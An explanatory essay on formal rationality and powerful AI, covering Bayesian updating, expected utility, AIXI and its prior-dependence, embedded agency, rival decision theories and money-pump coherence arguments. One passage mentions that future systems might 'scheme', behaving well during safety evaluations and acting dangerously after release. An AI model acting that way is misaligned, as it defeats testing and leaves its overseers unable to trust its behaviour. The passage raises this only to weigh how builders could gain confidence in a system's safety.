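# Whether a powerful AI must be formally rational, and how rational its developers must be

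## The claim and the five things it can mean

Formal theories of rationality are mathematical accounts of how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions. Probability theory covers belief, and expected utility theory covers choice. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long used both as standards for human judgement. In artificial intelligence (AI), the theories also raise the questions of whether a machine that could match or surpass people at most tasks would have to follow them, and whether its developers would have to understand them, or follow them too.

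Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early and strong answer in *The Martial Art of Rationality*, an essay of November 22, 2006 that compared training in good judgement to training in a martial art. He remarked in passing that he owed his understanding of rationality to work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote that succeeding at that work would require enough mastery of rationality to "build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, quote the remark and point out that it concerns AI research in general rather than AI safety.

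In the remark, "working rationalist" describes the machine, which reasons well whatever else it does. "Mastery" describes the makers, and it could mean that they have a theory they could write down, that they are excellent thinkers themselves, or both. Success might mean building a machine that can do a great deal, or one that can do a great deal without harming anyone. People can therefore disagree about the remark without noticing at first that they are discussing different parts of it.

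### Rational belief and rational choice

Yudkowsky's *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?* distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs to fit the evidence, so that they become more accurate. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. The goals can be anything the agent cares about, including other people's welfare. Both kinds are matters of method. Someone who bets her savings on a roulette number and wins gets what she wanted, but she can't rely on that method to get it again.

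The formal theories concern whether an intention fits one's beliefs and desires, so an AI could satisfy them completely while acting on a false belief or pursuing something terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her intention to mix it with tonic fits her desire and her belief, although on some accounts she has no reason to act on it. The entry also describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his other attitudes too.

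The formal account of belief starts from degrees of confidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls credences. A person who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, her credences in them should never be negative and should add up to 1. People easily break such rules. *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?* gives the example of someone who thinks Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. This cannot be right, because every accountant who plays jazz plays jazz.

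A second norm governs change. When evidence arrives, credences should move as Bayes' rule requires. With H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, the rule is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, whether H is true or false. Suppose a woman planning a long walk starts with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. She sees dark clouds, and she knows such clouds appear on 70% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. In 100 days like this one, she would expect 30 rainy days, 21 of them with dark clouds, and 70 dry days, 14 of them with dark clouds. That makes 35 cloudy mornings, and rain follows 21 of them. Her new credence should be 21 ÷ 35, or 0.6.

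What she should do about it depends on what she wants. The expected utility of an action is the value of each of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of that outcome and summed:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to such a walker, who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it keeps her dry and is worth 5 to her whether or not it rains. Walking dry without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. At a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Before she saw the clouds, the chance was 0.3 and leaving it had an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should have left it. The two actions have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 0.5.

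The numbers attached to outcomes represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. The same entry changes the walker's utilities to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry. The order of preference is the same as before, but at a 0.6 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for carrying it. Getting wet has become less bad relative to the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, which reverses the choice. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every choice the same. Most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference rather than pleasure, so the idea can apply to a machine whether or not it feels anything.

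Some limits of this apparatus affect every later argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The encyclopedia's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), treats expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four areas of trouble for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Nobody can carry out the full calculation for most real problems. Yudkowsky concedes this in *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?*, comparing the attempt to predicting the stock market from the movements of quarks. A sensible claim about rational AI therefore has to be about approximation, and much depends on how close the approximation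 must be, and in which respects.

Expected utility theory is primarily a standard for how people should decide. Economists have often used it to predict how people do decide, and in many real situations those predictions fail. The claim that a powerful AI will maximise expected utility is also a prediction, so showing that the theory is a good standard does not show that the claim is true.

### Five claims

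A powerful AI here means one that can achieve goals across many different environments, including ones its builders did not prepare it for. A chess program that beats every human player is not powerful in this sense, because it can do nothing outside chess. Power also requires more than knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research proposal on safer AI, separates an agent's intelligence (its ability to acquire and use knowledge) from its affordances (its ability to act in the world) and its goal-directedness. A system that understood the world very well but had no means or inclination to act on that understanding would be powerful only through the people who consulted it.

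With that settled, Yudkowsky's remark and others like it can express any of five claims:

1. A powerful AI will behave as if it were rational. An observer could assign it credences and utilities under which its choices come out, at least approximately, as the ones with the highest expected utility.
2. A powerful AI will contain working parts that approximate rational belief and choice, such as a part that keeps track of how likely things are and a part that compares actions by their probable results.
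3. Its builders need an explicit theory of rationality to make it powerful.
4. Its builders need an explicit theory of rationality to make it safe.
5. Its builders must themselves reason unusually well.

The first two meanings are about the machine's behaviour and its internal workings. The next two are about what its builders know, and the last is about how they think. These call for different kinds of evidence. Observers can test behaviour by offering a system choices. To learn about its internal workings, someone has to look inside or find an argument that no other design could do the job. What builders need to know is partly a historical question, which the record of successful and failed AI projects can help answer.

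The supporting arguments also differ. The best-known argument for rational behaviour is that a trader can turn an agent with inconsistent preferences into a "money pump" by offering it a series of exchanges that it accepts one by one and that together leave it poorer. Even if this argument works, it applies to the agent, not its builders. The claim that builders need a theory to make a powerful AI rests instead on the view that efficient reasoning follows from a few compact principles that people would have to discover first.

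### How the claims come apart

Rational behaviour does not require rational internal processes. Chess endgame tablebases are huge files that record the result of best play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. A program that looks up its moves in one can play those positions perfectly without weighing evidence or searching through future positions during play. Nobody could store a table like that for the world at large, which is a good reason to expect that a powerful AI will work out at least some of its answers as it goes. But the inference from rational behaviour to rational internal processes then depends on an additional premise about memory and computation.

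An AI can also have rational working parts without behaving as a rational agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system called Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates causal theories to explain its observations with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would ideally handle uncertainty as probability theory requires. The design is deliberately non-agentic, so the system would have beliefs but no goals of its own. Whether anyone can build it and keep it free of goals is a separate question, but the design is enough to show that epistemic rationality does not entail instrumental rationality. A person who predicts "rational working parts" should therefore specify which kind of rationality they mean.

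The example of evolution shows that both claims about the machine are separate from the claim that builders need a theory to make it powerful. Natural selection used no theory of probability. It preserved whatever variations left more descendants, and it produced brains that now operate in every climate on Earth and have sent people to the Moon. So powerful minds can arise without an explicit theory. Defenders of the claim can answer that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and countless organisms, while engineers have limited time and resources. That is a fair reply, but it replaces the claim that no one can build a powerful mind without a theory with the claim that no one can do it by evolution's method in the time available.

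Engineers now use a process that resembles evolution in the relevant respect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, notes that developers generally train today's advanced systems by deep learning. A training program adjusts a very large set of numerical settings until the outputs score well, and no one writes the reasoning in by hand. Rice and Manheim observe that the resulting models tend to be uninterpretable. Developers use plenty of theory about optimisation and statistics, but they do not work from an explicit account of how the system reasons.

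Humans are also evidence against a strict reading of the behavioural claim. People are the most capable general agents that evolution has produced, yet they still commit the conjunction fallacy when judging the odds on Bill the accountant. At least up to the human level, then, power evidently doesn't require perfect coherence.

A theory of rationality could be unnecessary for making an AI powerful and still be necessary for making it safe, because trial and error works better for capability than for safety. When a system solves a hard problem, its builders can see that it has, and they can keep whatever change to the training brought that about. Harmlessness is harder to observe, since the absence of bad behaviour in tests is limited evidence about situations outside them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that this evidence would be weaker still if future systems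 could "scheme", that is, behave well during safety evaluations in order to act dangerously after release. Builders might then want theoretical grounds for confidence that no amount of testing could supply. This does not establish that the confidence must come from a theory of rationality rather than, say, better tools for inspecting trained models. But the success of deep learning alone does not refute the safety claim.

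A theory good enough to build a powerful AI would not automatically make the AI safe. An agent can be coherent and still dangerous, as the madman with the button is. A developer who could build an ideal maximiser of expected utility would still have to choose its utility function and find a way to make it keep that function.

Needing a theory is also different from being able to get one, as MIRI's recent history shows. For years the institute was among the main advocates of agent foundations, research that tries to make concepts like intelligence, agency and optimisation mathematically rigorous. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reports that MIRI has since moved away from the field because it grew pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. This pessimism is about timing, so a person can share it and still believe that safety requires such a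 theory, though that would leave them with little hope of making AI safe in time.

The claim about the developers' own reasoning is separate from the others, because knowing what a good reasoner would do is a different skill from doing it. A statistician may teach Bayes' rule for thirty years and still be the last to admit that her own project has failed. A shipwright may check every joint and take every complaint seriously without having any opinion about probability theory. Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2006, when he wrote that building an AI is far more demanding in most ways than the personal art of rationality, but easier in some, because a person who wants to think better has to work in real time with a brain she cannot rewire.

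Even so, he seems to have thought that AI requires exceptional people. According to *The final book of rationality* (2018), most people who hope to build general AI are merely above-average scientists and not formidable enough to succeed. This source is a blogger's paraphrase of his writings, so it is weak evidence for his exact position. Taken literally, the claim is about making AI powerful, and it would be false if a large, well-funded team of merely above-average scientists succeeded. Their success would not refute a different claim one could hold, that ordinary competence is enough for power but safety requires something rarer, such as a readiness to abandon a lucrative plan when the evidence turns against it.

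### Requirements, guarantees and tendencies

Each of the five claims also comes in several strengths. If a property is a necessary condition for a powerful AI, no AI could be powerful without it, so a single counterexample refutes the claim. A sufficient condition guarantees a powerful AI. A tendency is weaker than either. It means that more powerful systems will usually have more of the property, perhaps because training or competition pushes them that way. A tendency can have some exceptions, but too many would refute it.

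Coherence is not sufficient for power. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes maximises expected utility whatever it does, because every action has the same expected utility, but it accomplishes nothing except by accident. The walker would also fail if she had her facts backwards and believed that dark clouds appear on 20% of rainy mornings and 70% of dry ones. On seeing dark clouds, she would apply Bayes' rule correctly, lower her probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.11, and leave her umbrella at home on the mornings when she needs it. Achieving goals across many environments takes accurate information and real goals as well as consistency.

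People often confuse the claim that a theory is necessary with the claim that it is sufficient, because a defender of theory can mean either. Rice and Manheim cite Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, who expects that people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, using a precise understanding of how agents work. If he is right, such a theory would be sufficient for building agents, but builders would not necessarily have to wait for it. People built bridges before the equations of mechanics existed, though bridges can now be designed from them.

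A claim of necessity always applies to some range of cases. "Builders need a theory" might cover every process that could ever produce a mind, in which case evolution refutes it, since evolution produced minds without a theory. It might cover human engineers in general, or only engineers who want results within a decade or two. The narrower versions are harder to refute but less interesting, because if more computing power would remove the need for a theory, that need is partly due to limited computing power.

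The claims about the machine are most plausible as tendencies. An argument that an incoherent agent can lose money shows that a loss is possible. Predicting how real systems will behave also requires assuming that something will expose the incoherence often enough to matter, and that the system, or whoever trains it, will respond by removing it. Both assumptions can hold to different degrees. An AI might become very consistent in the kinds of choice that its training tests heavily and remain inconsistent in kinds that seldom come up. This limits how far a safety plan can rely on the tendency. If nine in ten powerful AIs behaved like maximisers of expected utility, a plan that assumed all of them did would fail for the tenth, and planners couldn't tell from the tendency alone which one that was.

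## Formal models of an ideal agent, and where they are incomplete

The walker with the umbrella began with a credence of 0.3 in rain, based on years of experience with the weather. She could use Bayes' rule to revise that number but not to find it. A machine meant to work in any environment needs starting credences before it has observed anything. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set them, and in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it to define an ideal agent, which he called AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, describes this framework as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. If AIXI is the limit, an AI might have to resemble it more closely as it grows more powerful. That depends on what AIXI is and on what its definition leaves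 out.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method treats every possible explanation of the data as a computer program. If the data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, each program that prints such a string is a hypothesis about the source. Its starting weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. (In the programming language used, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) When a digit arrives, the method discards every program that would have printed a different digit and rescales the weights of the rest to add up to 1, which gives their new credences. The probability that the next digit will be a 1 is the combined credence of the remaining programs that print a 1 next.

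Two programs are enough to show the arithmetic, though in a real case infinitely many would fit the data. Suppose the data so far are 01. A 3-bit program prints 010101 and so on, and a 5-bit program prints 01 followed by 1s forever. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 5/32, so their credences are 0.8 and 0.2. The method therefore gives a probability of 0.8 that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1 instead, the short program is eliminated and the credence of the long one rises from 0.2 to 1. This is Bayes' rule with P(E given H) equal to either 1 or 0. In the general version, programs can also assign probabilities to digits, and a program that predicts badly loses credence gradually.

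*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Occam's razor, which favours simple theories, and to Epicurus's principle of keeping every theory that fits the observations. If a computable rule generates the digits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that rule (recounted in Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). The choice of programming language changes that length by at most a constant, because a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one language to another.

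No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. If we ran more and more programs for longer and longer, the total weight found for a given string would rise towards its true value, but we would never know how far below that value it still was.

### From prediction to action

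Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas AIXI also acts. At each step t it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts. If the agent plans as far as step m, its rule, in a form that follows Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is:

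a(t) = argmax over a(t) Σ over e(t) … max over a(m) Σ over e(m) [r(t) + … + r(m)] × Σ 2^(−length of q)

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the series of actions from step 1 to step m, prints the whole series of percepts. It is the total Solomonoff weight of the programs that would produce one complete course of events, including everything that has already happened, so programs that contradict the past contribute nothing. The bracket is the reward still to come on that course. Moving left, the rule alternates between averaging over what the world might do and picking the best action at each later step, until it reaches the action to take now.

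Planning lets an agent work out when exploring is worthwhile. For example, an agent can press one of two levers each round, and it has two hypotheses about their rewards, with credences 0.8 and 0.2. Under both hypotheses, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 per press. The right lever gives 0 under the likelier hypothesis and 1 under the other. With three rounds to go, pressing left each time yields 1.5, while trying the right lever once and then staying with the better lever yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 on average. With ten rounds to go, pressing left each time yields 5, and trying the right lever first yields 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6 on average. So the agent experiments when it has ten rounds left but not when it has three. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI needs no separate preference for novelty, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total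 reward.

Hutter and Shane Legg turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy π (a complete rule for choosing actions) as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Simpler environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted sum of expected rewards.

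AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, but it doesn't earn the most in each one. In the three-round lever game, an agent that plans this way keeps pressing the left lever and earns 1.5, while one that always pressed right would earn 3 if that lever happened to give a reward. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, and AIXI is further from being computable than the predictor. Meulemans and colleagues note that no program can settle on AIXI's choices, even if it revises its answer forever, but one can settle on actions that are almost the best.

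### The axioms behind the agent, and the prior they leave open

AIXI's definition simply assumes that an agent should weight rewards by probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from something simpler. They consider a decision maker who faces contracts, each of which lists what she gains or loses under every possible outcome. She is rational in their sense if she meets four conditions:

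1. She has a verdict on every contract: acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract is acceptable exactly when its mirror image, with gains and losses swapped, is rejectable.
3. Any multiple or sum of acceptable contracts is acceptable.
4. She accepts every contract that cannot lose and never accepts one that is sure to lose.

These conditions imply that one set of probabilities explains all her verdicts. She accepts a contract if its expected value under those probabilities is positive and rejects it if it is negative. Suppose the walker is indifferent to a contract that pays her $100 if it rains and costs her $150 if it stays dry. Her implied probability of rain is then 0.6, since 0.6 × 100 equals 0.4 × 150, even if she has never thought of a number. Bayes' rule follows from how she treats contracts that pay nothing unless some event occurs. The result extends to a series of decisions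 if she treats a whole plan of action as a single choice.

Much of the result depends on the first condition. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that a specialist with a single task needs much less. Someone choosing only between two pizza companies needs only to believe that one of them is on time more often. In their third condition, they also assume that the amounts in a contract already measure what the agent cares about. If the amounts were plain dollars, a sensible person could accept a small bet and refuse the same bet a thousand times larger.

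The axioms constrain the form of the agent's beliefs but don't specify its credences. An agent with absurd starting credences can satisfy all four axioms, so AIXI's authority as an ideal depends heavily on Solomonoff's method of choosing them. That method requires choosing a programming language, which hardly matters for prediction in the long run, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can matter enormously for action.

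Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish. It uses a programming language that gives nearly all of the prior weight to one world, which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. AIXI will then follow the policy unless its prospects in that world become very poor. In the ten-round lever game, even a credence of one half that pressing the right lever ends all reward would lower the expected value of trying it from 5.6 to 2.8, compared with 5 for always pressing left. The agent therefore never presses right, and because pressing left gives the same reward on every hypothesis, it never sees evidence that could correct its belief. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it forecast, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it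 took.

As a result, an AIXI built on one language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure of intelligence uses another. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores almost the maximum in some language. In a game of predicting digits, a dogmatic AIXI could get only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior under which AIXItl, a variant with limits on running time and program length, takes no action at all. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the chosen language.

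These languages are contrived, as a defender can point out, but nobody has found an agreed test for a natural language. Requiring short translations to and from a reference language only means that someone must choose the reference. Forced exploration eventually overcomes the influence of any prior, but it requires the agent to try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Genewein and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, training on as much data from as many interesting sources as possible. That seems sensible for engineers, but it means that the experience developers choose to supply partly takes over the role intended for the prior.

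### An agent inside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but can't be altered by anything in the game. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about. If it reasoned as AIXI does, it would recognize that damage to its processor could change its observations and rewards, but never that it could change how it chooses.

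*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of its environment. One of them follows from AIXI's definition. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. When two AIXIs meet, neither has a hypothesis that describes the other, so their predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge on the truth. Adding the missing opponent to the hypotheses does not help, because the addition changes how each agent behaves, and the new behaviour may again be missing.

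Researchers at MIRI found a way around this circularity in 2015. They gave the programs on the list access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that may themselves consult the same device. To avoid contradictions, the oracle sometimes answers at random. An agent that reasons over these programs is itself on the list. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because a program can approximate at least one such oracle in the limit. They consider it a serious weakness that the approach still describes an agent with unlimited computation.

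They also tested the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI, where a single Solomonoff predictor forecasts the agent's actions along with its percepts. It can fail even in a very simple environment, in which the action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward is the same digit. A person would see the pattern within a few rounds, but for some sequences of actions the predictor never reliably assigns a high probability to the reward matching the action. These sequences are uncomputable and picked by an adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices. A version with rescaled probabilities does learn every deterministic environment.

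In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues extended the idea to agents whose hypotheses are entire universes that include the agent itself. Because such an agent is uncertain which universe it inhabits, it is also uncertain about what it will do. They proved that these agents can form consistent predictions of one another, however many layers deep the mutual prediction runs. But the agents are still uncomputable, they must all share the same oracle, and any practical version would probably lack the property on which the convergence proofs depend. How an agent can safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure is still an open question. Dogmatic beliefs can even become worse, since an embedded agent may treat deviating from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

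### Uncertainty about logical facts

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI have unlimited computing time, so they are never uncertain about what their own hypotheses imply. Real reasoners constantly face this uncertainty, as when an engineer has a program's complete code but doesn't know what it will print. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow for this kind of doubt, because they require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Anyone unsure about the trillion trillionth digit of pi therefore breaks them, although a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit seems perfectly reasonable.

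Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction in 2016 to fill the gap. Genewein and colleagues list it among the frameworks that AIXI's limitations have motivated. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises them day by day while a separate program proves theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market. The procedure counts as a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

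That one condition implies that each price converges and that, in the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. If a simple program generates theorems whose proofs take longer and longer to find, the inductor eventually assigns them high probability long before the proofs arrive. If no efficient method can predict certain digits of pi better than chance, the price of each possible value settles near 0.1. But these guarantees concern the long run. On any given day the prices may be inconsistent, there is no useful bound on how long errors last, and the known construction is far too slow to use. Still, logical induction shows that good reasoning under logical uncertainty can have an exact definition, and that a reasoner can meet it without being fully coherent at any particular time.

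### Newcomb's problem and rival decision theories

The expected utility formula uses the probability of an outcome "given" an action, and philosophers disagree about what "given" should mean. The main answers lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and she may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that one, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

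Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about what is in the closed box. If she takes only the closed box, it is 99% likely to be full, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the closed box is 99% likely to be empty, so that choice is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under this theory, she should take only the closed box, and the same is true for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

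Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes, and the money is already in the box or it isn't. If p is her credence that the box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A friend who could see into the closed box would tell her to take both, whether it was full or empty. Supporters of the evidential answer reply that people who take both boxes average about $11,000, while those who take only the closed box average $990,000. Causal theorists accept these averages but say that the predictor has rewarded people for being disposed to choose badly, and that a player who finds the box empty could not have won the million by choosing differently.

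In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, the player chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it occurs, including in the predictor's model of her. She takes one box under this theory too. The theory differs from evidential decision theory when an action is a symptom of something the agent can't change. If smoking were harmless but a gene caused both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes, smoking would be evidence of having the gene. By the simplest evidential calculation, a smoker should then abstain, even though abstaining can't change her genes. Under functional decision theory she can smoke, because whether she has the gene doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure. But to apply the theory, she has to work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an answer that it does not give, and Meulemans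 and colleagues observe that there is no well-defined mathematics for this yet.

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents reason evidentially. They discuss a case that developers could set up, in which two copies of one AI play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, but an evidential agent cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal theory suits only an agent that stands outside the system it models, and that today's models estimate the conditional probabilities that evidential reasoning needs. A causal theorist can accept the second point as a fact about how the models work and still deny that either copy's choice affects the other's.

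The theories agree on most decisions, including the umbrella one, because the choice gives no evidence about anything it doesn't cause. Where they disagree, there is no single ideal agent to approximate. Standard AIXI learns about its environment from percepts and treats its own actions as inputs, so it reasons causally. Joint AIXI treats both its percepts and its actions as evidence about its environment.

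### From the limit to real systems

If the prior and the decision theory were settled, AIXI's score would be an upper bound, but the bound alone wouldn't show how a high-scoring agent works inside. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the top score, and their proof uses an agent that looks up its actions in a table. The table stores what AIXI would do for a long initial stretch, after which discounting makes further rewards negligible. The agent doesn't weigh hypotheses or plan. As with the chess tablebases, only limits on memory and computing power rule out such a design.

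Limited resources also weaken the inference, because the best agent that fits on a given computer may work quite differently from the best agent with no limits. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately yield a recipe for a modern engine. The comparison can be extended to Carnot's ideal cycle, whose efficiency no heat engine can beat. Car engines don't run on that cycle, and engineers improved them without trying to make them do so. The score is also an average over all computable worlds, while any actual AI has to work in this one. A system with the right habits built in can do better here than a universal learner that must first rule out countless other worlds.

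The best evidence that current AI somewhat resembles these formal models comes from how developers train language models. During the first stage of training, a model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and receives a penalty that grows as the probability it gave the actual piece shrinks. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. A low total penalty amounts to a short encoding of the text, so this training rewards compression, much as Solomonoff's weights do. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, and note that AIXI would add explicit planning. They call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also grant that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that superintelligence may arrive before anyone unifies the theory with the practice.

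A modest version of the inference holds for prediction. The average penalty a model pays beyond the lowest achievable one measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones, so two systems that both come close to the minimum on the same data must give similar probabilities on that data, however they compute them. There is no comparable result for action. A policy that is close to the best under one prior can be close to the worst under another, so anyone who predicts that powerful systems will act like AIXI also has to specify the prior.

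## Whether a powerful agent must have consistent preferences

Predicting that a powerful AI will act like AIXI requires specifying its prior, but predicting only that it will behave as if it were maximising expected utility does not. The usual argument for the weaker prediction starts from money pumps and relies on a precise definition of "consistent" preferences, which economists had worked out long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

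### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for expected utility theory to describe them. They considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. The theorem uses four axioms:

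1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, provided that it gets the same thing, C, whenever the chance doesn't come off.
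4. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.

An agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The walker with the umbrella shows how the axioms produce a utility function. She likes walking dry without an umbrella best, carrying the umbrella less, and getting wet least. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of rain at which she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and risking a soaking. The utility of carrying it equals her chance of staying dry if she takes that risk, so it is 0.5 if the chance of rain is 0.5, and only 0.2 for someone who would risk a soaking until the chance of rain reached 0.8. Independence then lets us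 replace each outcome in a more complicated lottery with an equivalent gamble between the best and the worst. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

The theorem links two descriptions of an agent and contains nothing about losses, but writers on AI have often read more into it. For example, *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of one early forecast about AI behaviour, says the theorem demonstrates that other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process that doesn't maximise expected utility. That claim is separate from the theorem and needs its own argument.

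### The argument from exploitation

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that follows a dominated strategy ends up worse off, by its own lights, than it had to be. The exploitation argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that is not representable as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies.
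2. Powerful AIs will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So powerful AIs will be representable as expected utility maximisers.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) traces the argument to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and to Yudkowsky. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He thought a system could always describe its preferences this way unless it had "vulnerabilities" that made it lose resources without benefit. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019) develops the idea, arguing that a large family of theorems all point to the same mathematical structure. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, attacks the first premise and quotes both men along with many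 later writers.

The premise is strongest when preferences are circular. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with an apple and £1. A trader offers it a banana, then a carrot, then an apple, and it accepts each time, ending up with an apple and 97p. After 33 rounds it has an apple and a penny, whereas if it had refused every trade it would still have the apple and £1.

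A trader can exploit a violation of independence in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers a beach holiday to a mountain holiday, but would rather have a coin flip between the mountains and staying at home than one between the beach and staying at home. It holds a ticket for the beach flip and pays a penny to exchange it for the mountain flip. If the agent then wins the mountain holiday, it pays another penny to change to the beach. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent gets what the original ticket would have given it, minus one or two pennies.

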